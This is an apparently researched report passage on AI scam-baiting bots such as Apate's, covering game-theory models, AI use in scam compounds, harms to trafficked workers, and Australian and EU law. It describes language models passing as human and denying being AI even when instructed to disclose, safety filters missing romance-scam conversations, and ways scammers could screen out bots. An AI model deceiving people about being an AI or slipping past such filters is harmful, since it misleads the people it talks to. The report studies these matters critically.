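Account holders also need a quick way to challenge a freeze, and a warning flag should expire unless new evidence supports it. Otherwise someone who recovers a hijacked account could have trouble receiving money long after the scammers have stopped using it. Neither Apate nor CommBank has published how many accounts it flagged by mistake.

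## What happens when scammers screen for bots or use AI themselves?

Scammers who use AI lose less when a bot wastes their time, but they still have to tell victims where to send the money. Apate's bots should therefore remain useful for finding payment accounts even if they lose most of their value as time-wasters. Better screening threatens both uses, because a scammer who recognises a bot early leaves without revealing anything.

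Kaafar argues that game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, favours the defender. Kaafar also estimates that scammers already use AI in 20% to 30% of text conversations. Two recent papers model the contest mathematically, but neither shows that defenders have a general advantage. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, October 2026), which Kaafar co-wrote, simulates scam calls as a game between two AI players. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, November 2026) models how a scammer's suspicion grows during a conversation.

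### What AI already does in scam compounds

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams that end in a fake investment. Most were trafficking survivors who had done the low-level work, but 30 had other roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate and polish their own drafts. Fewer than 35% described more advanced uses, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

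Kaafar's estimate of 20% to 30% is much lower than the 34 out of 34 in the interviews, but the two figures may measure different things. "Using AI" can mean copying a reply from ChatGPT or having a program run the whole conversation. The interviews also covered compounds in South-East Asia, while Apate deals with many kinds of scam.

Gressel and colleagues describe 87% of scam labour as suitable for automation. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, mostly through scripted text. The other 13% included managers, technical staff and the specialists who took the money. The researchers didn't measure how much of the work done by the 87% AI could take over. None of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying AI companies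 for automated access to their models.

The researchers also tested whether AI could build trust. In their trial, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI.

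This is good evidence that AI can do the job, but weaker evidence that it does it better than a professional scammer. The human partners had only six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's experience, and they recommended a different app than the AI did. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each conversation, whereas a scammer has to keep a stranger interested.

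The AI's methods of passing as human would work just as well for a baiting bot. It waited minutes before answering, made small typing errors, split long messages and went offline at night. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse. But when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. This was fairly easy, because they had a week of messages to look back on and only two partners to choose between. Still, a scammer who knows that bots are common is suspicious from the start, which the volunteers were not.

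Software companies now sell AI tools suited to scamming. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program, SCRM Champion, handled conversations on 15 platforms and generated automatic replies. The other set included a GPT-4 chatbot that helped workers play a role, such as an expert in some profession. A monitoring program could draw on more than 20 AI models, apparently to report on how employees behaved. The company behind SCRM Champion closed in December 2025, but its web pages then redirected visitors to a similar product.

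Crime statistics give a much lower figure for AI than Kaafar or the insiders. Сизов reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of about US$893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the US$20.9 billion the FBI recorded for all online crime that year. The true share is probably much higher, since a victim who thinks they are talking to a person has no reason to mention AI.

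### How a scammer could spot a bot

Scammers who screen too strictly lose people who would have paid, so their best test is one that real victims pass easily and bots don't.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) found in *Are You Human?* that simple tasks such as counting letters exposed language models 78.4% of the time, but current models are much better at such tasks. A scammer screening for bots on the phone could instead listen for delays, interrupt mid-sentence, or ask about something the persona said ten minutes earlier.

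Scammers can also share what they learn. Di Girolamo found a 2024 job advertisement for a developer to build SCRM Champion. The job included building a way for users to check whether others in the same network had already talked to a target. This may have been meant to stop two workers approaching the same person, but a gang could also use it to warn everyone about a bot's phone number or account. Apate would then have to replace its numbers as well as its personas.

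Scammers could screen for bots by demanding a small real payment, such as a $20 gift card, before spending an hour on anyone. This test would be harder to get around, because a bot can act confused or frightened but can't pay unless someone is willing to send money to criminals. The bot could stall, but that would achieve little if the scammer gave every target only five minutes to pay. The test would also put off some real victims, which would make them safer even if it defeated the bots.

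### Ten tactics a side

In the simulations by Basta and colleagues, an AI scammer posed as an official from a bank or similar institution and tried to get the name, number, expiry date and security code on a card. An AI bot posed as the victim and tried to keep the scammer talking for up to 50 turns, where a turn is one message from each side. Before each message, the AI sending it chose one of ten tactics. The scammer's tactics included urgency, authority, reassurance, technical jargon and hanging up. The bot's included delaying, reporting technical difficulties, questioning the scammer's story, pretending to be naive and inventing information.

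After each turn, the scammer's payoff was

1/(1 − F) + 5 × (1 − e^(−0.15r)) − 5 × t/50 + W

Here F is the fraction of the card details the scammer has, r is the number of other personal details, such as an address, and t is the turn number. W is 15 if the scammer hangs up early, 100 if the scammer gets all the card details, and 0 otherwise. The researchers cap the first term at 100 because it would otherwise be infinite when F reaches 1. The bot's payoff is the negative of the scammer's.

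For example, a scammer who has half the card details and three other details at turn 25 gets 2 points for the card and 1.8 for the other details, but loses 2.5 for time, for a total of 1.3. Hanging up then would add 15 points. A complete card is worth far more, so the scammer should stay only if there is a reasonable chance of getting the rest.

The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random a third of the time. If one player chose rock more often, the other could win more by playing paper. For the scam game, Basta and colleagues averaged the payoffs for each pair of tactics and calculated the best mix for both sides.

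They played 100 games with each of three language models. The bot's best mix of tactics depended on the model. With DeepSeek, it should question the scammer's story 72% of the time, while with GPT-4 it should mostly invent information. For all three models, the best mix included delaying between 12% and 29% of the time.

Each player could see the results of the 20 most recent games and adjust its tactics without further training. The bots' choices were 29% to 80% closer to the equilibrium than random choices, on a standard measure of distance. But the researchers calculated the equilibrium from the same games, so this isn't an independent test. More usefully, DeepSeek's conversations averaged 42 turns, compared with 23 in an earlier Macquarie system that didn't adjust its tactics, but GPT-4's conversations didn't get longer.

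### What it means to win a game with invented card details

| Model | Average length | Scammer got all card details | Scammer won | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 42 turns | 13% | 41% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 35 turns | 11% | 49% | 0.067 |
| Mixtral | 29 turns | 24% | 88% | 0.978 |

The game value is the scammer's average payoff per turn when both sides play their best mix of strategies. Zero means parity, and a positive number means the scammer has the advantage. The bots did no better than parity by this measure, so Kaafar's own paper doesn't support the claim that game theory favours the defender.

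It doesn't refute the claim either, because where the scoring sets zero is arbitrary. The formula gives the scammer one point a turn for having no card details, since 1/(1 − 0) is 1. Subtracting that point from every turn wouldn't change anyone's best tactics, but it would make all three game values negative, which would count as an advantage for the bot. To find out who benefits, one would have to compare the scammer's result with what they could have earned by calling somebody else.

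The win rates are also hard to interpret, because Basta and colleagues don't define a win and scammers won far more games than they completed cards. Many of the other wins were probably hang-ups, for which the scammer gets 15 points. Mixtral's games averaged 29 turns, so at most 58% of them can have reached turn 50, and at least 42% ended early. Only 24% ended early with a complete card, so the scammer must have hung up in at least 18%. But the paper lists hanging up as less than 0.1% of the scammers' moves, or about four games per model at most, which is too few to fit these game lengths.

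The card details are invented, so a scammer who gets all four has spent perhaps 40 turns on something worthless. For a bot meant to waste scammers' time, this is a much better result than a scammer hanging up after two turns. The payoffs reverse this ranking, giving the scammer at least 100 points for the worthless card and about 15 for hanging up early.

The results also don't show which model is the best baiter, because the same model played both sides. DeepSeek's scammers may have won less often because DeepSeek is a good bot or because it is a bad scammer. Its most common tactic as a bot, questioning the scammer's story, might also work less well on human scammers, who often talk over their victims, than on AI scammers, which answer one question after another.

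Basta and colleagues estimate that their bot would need 1.5 to 6 seconds to choose a tactic and write a reply. They consider this acceptable because human baiters also pause, but the delay is five to 20 times the 300 milliseconds that Kaafar said a phone bot has to respond. The method therefore seems better suited to text than to calls, at least with these models, which are now old.

### How a scammer becomes suspicious

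Basta and colleagues leave out the scammer's uncertainty about whether the target is real. The model by Satyam and colleagues is based on this uncertainty. The scammer starts with an estimate of how likely the target is to be a real victim and revises it after each exchange.

The model sorts the target's behaviour into three signals. Green looks like a real victim, yellow is ambiguous and red is suspicious. The scammer then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

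new belief = V × p / (V × p + B × (1 − p))

Here p is the scammer's belief that the target is real, V is the chance that a real victim would give this signal, and B is the chance that a bot would. Suppose 30% of targets are bots, so the scammer starts out 70% sure that this one is real. The first signal is red, which real victims give 5% of the time and bots 30%. The scammer's belief falls to 0.05 × 0.7 divided by (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3), or 28%. The other signals work the same way.

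| Signal | Chance from a real victim | Chance from a bot | Belief after one signal, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% |

Satyam and colleagues chose these chances so that the scammer would need several exchanges to reach a conclusion, but an ordinary bot is still easy to catch. In ten exchanges, it would give on average two green signals, five yellow and three red, which would reduce the scammer's belief from 70% to less than 1%. A bot that is compliant or emotional gives more green signals and lasts longer.

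How far the conversation goes depends on how sure the scammer is that the target is real. The scammer first builds trust, then introduces the story, requests payment and discloses where to send the money. A scammer who is 70% sure has an 82% chance of moving from the first stage to the second in any one exchange. After a single red signal, the chance is 35%. Once the scammer reaches the last stage and decides to go ahead, a bot gets the account 85% of the time if it asks for details and 30% of the time if it doesn't.

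The scammer's payoff rises by 100 for a payment, and falls by 5 for each turn spent on a bot and by 20 for abandoning a conversation. The bot's payoff rises by 3 for each turn and by 150 for an account the scammer reveals. The scammer loses nothing for revealing an account to a bot or, unrealistically, for time spent on a real victim. The researchers count lost accounts in a separate set of simulations, where scammers start with 50 accounts and can't replace them.

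Satyam and colleagues adjusted two of the costs to fit real conversations from the email study by Siadati, who is also an author of this paper, and chose most of the others themselves. They present the results as evidence about incentives, not as forecasts. Everything that follows comes from simulated conversations.

### How many bots would make scamming unprofitable?

In the simulations, scammers start losing money when bots make up 55% to 60% of their contacts. Bots collect the most intelligence when they make up about 45%. Above that, scammers become so suspicious that the extra bots don't make up for the conversations that end early.

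| Bot share | Bots that obtain an account | Accounts per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 23% | 69 |
| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

Apate is far below these shares. By the earlier estimate, its bots answer fewer than one in 2,000 scam calls in Australia. Their share of real conversations is probably higher, because most people hang up on scammers and the bots don't. If one person in 50 played along, and every bot did, bots that answered one in 2,000 calls would have about 2.4% of the conversations. At such low shares, Apate doesn't have to choose between intelligence and disruption. Doubling the number of bots would roughly double the accounts they obtain, and scammers would hardly notice.

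Adding bots does little for the real victims a scammer reaches. In the model, scammers get money from about half of these people until the bot share is very high. Suspicion makes scammers abandon bots much more often than victims. At moderate bot shares, the benefit therefore comes from the information and from scammers' lower profits, not from scammers wrongly giving up on real people.

The 55% to 60% threshold also depends heavily on how much scammers earn from real victims. When bots make up 30% of contacts, scammers earn an average of 52.9 points from each real victim and lose an average of 32.3 on each bot. If those averages stayed the same, scammers would break even when bots made up 52.9/(52.9 + 32.3), or 62%, of their contacts, which is close to the simulated result.

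But the model contains only bots and real victims, and the victims pay 53% of the time. Real scammers also spend time on people who get suspicious and never pay. By the same calculation, the threshold would be 14% if the average person who isn't a bot brought in only a tenth as much as in the model, and 94% if they brought in ten times as much.

The real threshold could be higher or lower than 55% to 60%. In the model, one payment covers the cost of 20 turns with a bot. At the 20 US cents a minute that VICE gave for call-centre labour, a theft of US$1,000 would pay for 83 hours of talking. This suggests a much higher threshold, but real scams rarely succeed, which suggests a lower one. Without figures for both effects, the model's range shouldn't serve as a target for Apate or others. It is safer to conclude that such a threshold exists and that a few bots won't reach it.

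### When scammers and bots both improve

Satyam and colleagues rate the scammer's ability to detect bots and the bot's ability to mimic victims on a scale from 0 to 1. Better detection makes the signals from victims and bots easier to tell apart, while better mimicry makes a bot's signals more like a victim's. The table shows how often bots obtain an account when 30% of the targets are bots.

| Who improves | Detection | Mimicry | Bots that obtain an account |
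|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| Only scammers | 1 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Only defenders | 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.75 | 36.7% |

The researchers conclude from the last row that the defender wins when both sides improve at the same pace, but the paces they used aren't equal. The defender's mimicry goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, while the scammer's detection goes from 0 to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, so the defender is ahead at every step after the start.

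The paper's formulas allow a fairer comparison, based on how much evidence an average exchange with a bot gives the scammer. When detection is 0.5 and mimicry 0.75, the scammer gets almost two-thirds less evidence than at the start, which explains why the bots do so well. When both are 0.5, the scammer gets about 7% more evidence than at the start, even if the formulas are combined in the order that suits the defender. So if the improvements were really equal, the bots would be about as easy to recognise as before. The gain in the table comes mostly from the defender's lead.

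Better detection also changes how a bot should behave. At first, a bot that pushes for account details obtains an account in 22.9% of conversations, compared with 9.9% for one that waits for the scammer to offer them. With detection at only 0.25, the rates are 9.7% and 9.4%, so pushing has almost no advantage. A bot can still ask where to send the money, because the model treats a request for payment instructions as compliant behaviour that a willing victim would also show. Asking for further details or probing the account raises suspicion, because a willing victim has less reason to do either.

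Scammers also differ in how quickly they give up. The simulated bots got an account from 33% of persistent scammers but only 10% of cautious ones. If bots become common, cautious scammers may be the ones who stay in business, and disclosure rates from earlier years would then overstate how often bots get an account.

Game theory therefore doesn't favour Kaafar's side in general. The October paper finds parity at best, on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The November paper finds that defenders have an advantage if they improve faster than scammers, and that disclosure collapses if they don't improve at all. Apate might well stay ahead by learning from its own recordings, but a large gang with its own AI specialists might match that advantage in data and effort.

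Both papers also come from people with a stake in the subject. Kaafar founded Apate, and Satyam and colleagues list Siadati's employer, Cybera, alongside Apate as an example of AI scam-baiting. The teams did publish results that are awkward for the business, such as Mixtral's scammers winning 88% of games. Neither team tested its model on live scammers, although Apate could do so by giving different bots different tactics and comparing the results.

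### When a scammer's time costs almost nothing

When a scammer is human, a conversation with a bot costs the gang much more than it costs the defender. A 16-minute conversation, the average in Wood and colleagues' transcripts, would cost a scam boss US$3.20 at VICE's price. Basta and colleagues estimate that running a bot on DeepSeek costs 10 to 30 US cents per conversation, not counting the software that handles speech. If an AI scammer costs about the same, each wasted conversation would cost the gang about as much as it costs the defender, and 11 to 32 times less than it would with a human scammer.

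Cheap conversations also let scammers pursue people they would once have ignored. By Herley's reasoning, a scammer who makes US$1,000 from each success and loses US$3.20 on each failure breaks even if about one person in 310 pays. If a failure costs 20 cents, one in 5,000 is enough. Bots that only waste time can't do much to prevent this, because a gang can run another copy of its AI whenever one is busy.

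Satyam and colleagues simulated scams in which each turn cost the scammer an eighth as much. Scammers stopped abandoning conversations, and their average profit rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points. The share of bots that obtained an account also rose, from 21.8% to 32.1%, because scammers stayed long enough to reveal one. If the loss on each bot also fell to an eighth, the break-even bot share in the simple calculation above would be about 93%. Cheaper AI therefore makes it much harder for bots to bankrupt scammers, though bots may get more information from them.

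The number of contacts matters more. In another simulation, the scammers contacted eight times as many people while the number of bots stayed the same. Their average profit per conversation nearly doubled, and they had 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 before running out of accounts, so their total profit was about seven times as high. To prevent this, the defender would have to add bots as fast as scammers add contacts, which is affordable if both sides use similar software.

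In all of these simulations, the scammers ran out of bank accounts before the defenders ran out of email identities. The researchers built this in by giving the scammers 50 accounts and the defenders 1,000 identities. They also assumed that every account a bot obtains becomes useless to the gang. Real gangs can buy new accounts, and real banks don't always act. Accounts are still a sensible target, because a gang that uses AI to write a million messages still can't easily open a million bank accounts.

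When a bot talks to an AI scammer, the length of the conversation is a poor measure of how much human time the bot has wasted, because the two programs could exchange messages for days without taking up an hour of anyone's work. If Kaafar's 20% to 30% is right, some of the scammers' time in Apate's totals may already come from such conversations. An AI scammer could also give out false account numbers on a large scale, so banks would have even more reason to check what the bots report.

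Bots may still be able to waste some valuable human time when scammers use AI. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists take over once a victim is ready to pay, because gangs don't trust anyone else with that stage. If AI does the earlier work, a bot that gets past it will reach one of the few people whose time is still expensive. A careful gang would keep account numbers away from its AI and have a specialist question each target before revealing one. The bot would then have to fool both the AI and an experienced scammer to get an account number.

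## Who could be harmed, and what does the law allow?

Some of the scammers who talk to Apate's bots are probably trafficked workers, and their bosses may punish them for the time they lose. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often that happens. No Australian court appears to have decided whether a phone company may let a bot answer and record a customer's call. In the European Union, a private company probably can't hide that its bot is an AI.

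### Targets and punishments in scam compounds

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in South-East Asian scam operations. That figure includes managers and people who joined willingly. But recruiters deceived most of the workers about the work or the conditions, and most of those who expected to commit fraud did not expect captivity or severe violence.

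The office interviewed 19 survivors in 2025 and reviewed accounts from 45 others. A Thai worker had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. A Bangladeshi worker's contract demanded $200,000 in profit over 18 months, or about $365 a day, so targets evidently vary widely. A Sri Lankan survivor said managers held people in water containers for hours if they missed monthly targets. At morning assemblies, managers often tortured low-performing teams in front of the others.

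Debt also keeps people working. Global China Pulse's *Lost in Salvation* describes a Ugandan man whose managers told him they owned him and made him work off an invented debt of US$2,500. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that the compound had charged for "breathing seaside air".

Di Girolamo found that a monitoring program sold to scammers took random screenshots of workers' screens and tracked the emotions in targets' replies, probably to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. A manager using it might notice a worker spending hours on someone who never pays.

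Raids have freed thousands of people, including about 7,000 near the Thailand-Myanmar border in February 2025. But the campaign group We Are Not For Sale cites a June 2026 Reuters report that more than 5,300 people may still be trapped there. OHCHR says gangs quickly replace the workers they lose.

These accounts don't show how many of Apate's callers are coerced. Gressel and colleagues studied romance scams conducted by text. Someone in an ordinary phone scam centre may be able to resign, so the concern is greatest for Apate's text bots.

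### Could a bot get a worker beaten?

The objection to scam-baiting is that a bot takes time from a worker who has a target to meet, and the worker suffers for it instead of the boss. How serious this is depends partly on how managers choose whom to punish. If they punish everyone who brings in less than a fixed amount, bots that reduce payments lead to more punishments. If they always punish the worst teams, bots mainly change which teams are punished.

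One minute with a phone bot takes up about 0.1% of a worker's 16-hour shift. A chat that requires an hour of work over two such shifts takes up about 3% of the worker's time. The disappointment may matter more than the lost time, because a worker who has promised the boss a $5,000 payment has to explain why it never came.

The main reply is that every successful scam harms a victim and helps pay for the compound. OHCHR cites an estimate of US$64 billion a year in profits worldwide. Scamming successfully doesn't reliably free the workers either, since some survivors said managers refused to let them go even after they completed their contracts.

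This is a good reason to stop scams, but it doesn't show that wasting workers' time is the best way. Blocking a call also prevents a theft, and it takes seconds of the worker's time instead of an hour. The objection therefore counts most against bots that aim for record-length conversations. A bot that gets an account number and then politely ends the call does more for other victims and takes less of the worker's time.

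Researchers who bait scammers have considered the risk but haven't measured it. *Anansi* (2026), a study in which AI personas answered job scams, argues that baiting exposes scammers to nothing they wouldn't meet in their normal work. Real people also waste scammers' time, but some real people pay and the bots never do, so a large number of bots could still make it harder for scammers to hit their targets.

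A university review board approved the seven-week study by Spokoyny and colleagues, judging the risk to the people they studied to be minimal. The board was not assessing a commercial service with millions of conversations. The researchers left the outcomes for scammers to future work. Interviewers could get better evidence by asking survivors what managers did when a promising target turned out to be fake.

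The intelligence can also hurt people who were coerced. Some survivors told OHCHR that gangs forced them to open bank accounts or hand over existing ones. Experts warned that such people could permanently lose access to banking, and one Thai woman faced criminal charges over her accounts even after her rescue. A bank that stops payments to such an account should therefore consider whether the account holder is a trafficking victim.

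### When is it acceptable to deceive a scammer?

Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that scammers haven't consented to being deceived, but argue that the public interest in understanding and preventing scams outweighs this. One human baiter went further, telling Alsyefi and colleagues in an interview, "Ethically, I see zero issues."

The defence-of-others argument is strongest when deception protects someone a simpler measure wouldn't. Blocking a call protects the customer just as well as diverting it, so Apate's best justification is the information it collects.

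The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international group that campaigns against fraud, supports baiting under strict rules. Its article *Ethical Scam Baiting as an Intelligence Tool* says baiters must do nothing illegal, must not push scammers into acts they wouldn't otherwise commit, and must leave them with nothing they can use on future victims. The article illustrates why such rules matter with the example of baiters who used to persuade scammers to send them money, only for the scammers to get another victim to send it.

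Opponents say scam-baiting corrupts the people who do it. *Scambaiting*, published by the scam victims' support organisation SCARS, argues that baiters who make scammers lose time and money become scammers themselves. Mark Button, a criminologist at the University of Portsmouth, describes how the 419eater forum awarded trophies to members who persuaded scammers to get permanent tattoos or travel at least 200 miles. Many of the targets lived in poor West African communities, and some of the baiting was openly racist.

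Those are objections to humiliating people, which Apate doesn't need to do. But Button also warns that scammers have retaliated with hoax calls that send armed police to a baiter's home. If an AI persona invents an address where somebody lives, the police could be sent there. One of the baiters in the interviews checks that a persona's address doesn't belong to a real person, and a bot's designers should do the same.

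Apate's text bots reportedly start conversations with suspects, which raises a harder problem than replying to them. Without good evidence beforehand, the bots could deceive innocent people or encourage someone to attempt a fraud they hadn't planned. Spokoyny and colleagues' system never wrote first. It stopped writing when the other side stopped, and a person ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam.

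The objection about deceiving people no longer applies if the scammer is also an AI. According to 张, Kaafar said in 2023 that it would be a kind of victory if scam bots ended up talking only to anti-scam bots.

### Could criminals reuse the technology?

A system that can convincingly imitate a victim could also help someone commit fraud. For example, a fraudster could use a persona designed to sound like a confused older customer to ring a bank and ask for help resetting a password.

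Criminals don't need Apate for this, though. Gressel and colleagues found that commercial language models readily posed as humans and denied being AI, even when the researchers instructed them to disclose it. The three safety filters they tested detected none of the romance-scam conversations, because most messages looked like ordinary friendly chat.

Safety training caused more trouble for the researchers building a fake victim. Spokoyny and colleagues found that some models refused to reveal invented personal details or follow a scammer's requests. They got better results from newer open models with fewer restrictions, which scammers can use too.

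Basta and colleagues argue that the scam tactics from their simulations would probably fail on real victims, who respond to psychological pressure rather than a payoff formula. That is reasonable for the tactics, but it doesn't address someone reusing the fake victim. Apate's recordings may be more valuable to criminals than the tactics or the fake victim, because 2.5 million conversations would show which scripts keep people talking.

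Limiting access would help keep the recordings, cloned voices and tuned models away from criminals, though it can't stop a gang from building its own system. To limit access, Apate would need to check its customers and control which of their employees can create personas.

Logs of the bots' calls would let an investigator see whether a bot pressured someone, made up a dangerous detail or kept a genuine caller on the line. But they contain private conversations, so Apate would need to restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

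Someone outside the company should also audit the logs. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), a study of AI personas that chatted with suspected cybercriminals, researchers reviewed every message before sending it. That would be impossible on a live phone call and very expensive at Apate's scale. Spending one minute on each of the 2.5 million conversations so far would take one person about 22 working years. A random 1% sample would take about 420 hours but could easily miss rare, serious mistakes.

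### May a bot answer and record the call?

Australia's *Telecommunications (Interception) Act 1979* originally defined interception as listening to or recording a communication "in its passage" over the phone system without the knowledge of the person making it. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Is it legal to record a phone call in Australia?* explains that the current law bans intercepting a call or enabling someone else to do so. The phone company could therefore also be liable if diverting a call to Apate counts as interception.

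Honeypot numbers are the easier case. According to Hamilton Locke's *Recording private conversations*, the law is mainly concerned with third parties, not participants who record their own conversations. A scammer who rings a honeypot has dialled the bot operator's number, so the operator is presumably a participant.

The law is harder to apply to diverted calls. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, a call is still passing over the system until it becomes accessible to the intended recipient, which happens when that person's phone service receives it. Suppose a scammer dials a customer called Margaret, and TPG diverts the call to a bot. If Margaret is the intended recipient, her service never receives the call, and the bot may be a third party listening to it on the way. If the bot counts as the recipient, its operator is taking part in the call.

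The scammer meant to reach Margaret's number, so the first reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "intended". Existing cases don't settle the matter. *Furnari v Ziegert* (2016), for example, concerned a YouTube clip of a phone argument about the sale of a dog, but the two sides there had spoken to each other.

An exception for fighting fraud might cover diverting calls. An industry guideline from the Communications Alliance (2014) mentions interception to detect or prevent "fraudulent use" of a phone company's network, alongside interception under warrant. But "fraudulent use" could mean avoiding call charges rather than using the network to defraud customers. Public funding for Apate's research suggests that officials saw no obvious legal obstacle, but it doesn't settle whether diversion is legal.

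State and territory laws separately govern whether calls can be recorded. Hamilton Locke explains that most Australian states and territories require everyone in a private conversation to consent, while Queensland, Victoria and the Northern Territory generally allow a participant to record without the others' consent. These laws were written for conversations between people. A court would probably treat the company operating the bot as the participant, but that too is untested.

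A recorded notice at the start of the call would remove much of the doubt, but it would also warn the scammer, because private phones don't normally play one. Consent matters most when the filter mistakenly sends a bot a genuine caller, who might begin by discussing a medical appointment.

In the United States, federal law generally lets one participant record a call, but some states, including California, require the consent of everyone on it. The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also distinguishes the intended recipient from other people, so diverting calls raises much the same question there as in Australia. A company that stores and shares recordings in the UK must also comply with data protection law. Apate plans to open a London office, according to 张, so it will need to resolve these legal questions in more than one country.

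It's also unclear whether diverting calls to a bot satisfies Australian phone companies' duty to block confirmed scam calls as soon as practicable, because diverting a call isn't literally blocking it. ACMA's *VoiceHub breaches phone scam rules* (2025) describes a provider that failed to block such calls after another company had warned it, and the regulator directed it to comply. A regulator would probably accept diversion for suspected scams, but phone companies would be safer with a written answer.

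### Must the bot say that it is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has normally required companies to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a spoken statement at the start of a phone call. The bot must also say that it is an AI when someone asks, which would make scam-baiting nearly impossible.

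The Act makes an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, with safeguards for other people's rights. The law must specify for what purposes and in what circumstances someone may use an AI system, but it doesn't have to name a particular one. The Commission's example is an AI undercover agent.

A private company probably can't rely on this exception just because it fights fraud. The Commission says the exception may cover police and "other Union or national public authorities", but doesn't mention private companies acting on their own. Apate would have a better case if it ran the bots for the police under a national law that authorised the activity. A bank that used the bots only to protect its own customers would have a weaker case.

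The guidelines do contain a small hint that some private companies could qualify for the exception. They list banks' AI hotlines for reporting fraud among the systems that can't use it, because those hotlines are open to the public. That would be an odd example if no private company could ever qualify. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

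The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. Selling bots to a German phone company would clearly raise that possibility. An Australian bot that happens to reach a scammer in Germany is less likely to be covered, because the Commission writes that incidental or unforeseeable use shouldn't be enough on its own.

Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and text, with the same exception for fighting crime and special treatment for some real-time content. If scammers could detect a mark in a bot's voice, they could screen out bots easily and reliably, even if the bots didn't have to announce themselves.

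In February 2024, the US restricted junk calls that use AI-generated voices, but Australia has made no equally clear rule, according to News Of The Area (2026). The US restrictions apply to outgoing calls, so they matter more for a bot that calls scammers than for one that answers them. Australia's Spam Act requires consent for unsolicited commercial messages, but it probably doesn't cover a bot that isn't selling anything.

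### Why banks and phone companies might buy the service

Australia will soon legally require more companies to fight scams. Under its Scams Prevention Framework, banks, phone companies and digital platforms must prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams (ASIC, *Scams Prevention Framework*). ASIC will supervise the banks, ACMA the phone companies, and Australia's competition regulator the platforms. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) gives the date the government's designation of these sectors took effect, and ASIC gives the later dates.

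| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2026 | Designation of the first sectors takes effect |
| 1 September 2026 | Companies must belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which will handle disputes |
| 31 March 2027 | Most duties begin |
| End of 2027 | Further duties expected |

The detailed rules could still be late. The government's draft code for banks would start on 31 March 2027 or the day after it is registered, whichever is later. By March 2026, the Treasury had identified 15 major and 16 minor delays in preparing the framework, according to ANAO, the national auditor.

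Companies have a strong reason to prepare for the new duties. Penalties can reach $50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The duties have not yet begun, but ASIC has already won a A$35 million penalty from a bank over failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

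Gilbert + Tobin also describes a proposal to reimburse victims automatically, without a full investigation, when their verified loss is below $3,000. The median loss reported to Scamwatch in 2025 was $400, so more than half of reported losses would probably fall below that limit.

Since October 2024, payment companies in the United Kingdom have had to repay eligible victims whom scammers trick into making bank transfers, as 张 notes. When the scheme began, the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so a warning about a mule account can save both of them money.

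Apate hasn't disclosed its prices, but a hypothetical example shows how a bank might judge them. If the service cost $1 million a year and the bank had to reimburse every loss, the service would need to prevent 334 losses of $3,000, or 2,500 losses of $400, to cover its cost. Avoiding one large penalty could be worth far more, if the service helped the bank show it had taken reasonable steps.

It is still uncertain whether it would help. The duties are to act against scams, and the published outlines don't require anyone to use bots. Buying Apate's alerts might increase a bank's legal risk if the bank didn't act on them. A customer who paid into an account that a bot had reported the day before would have good reason to ask why the bank let the payment through.
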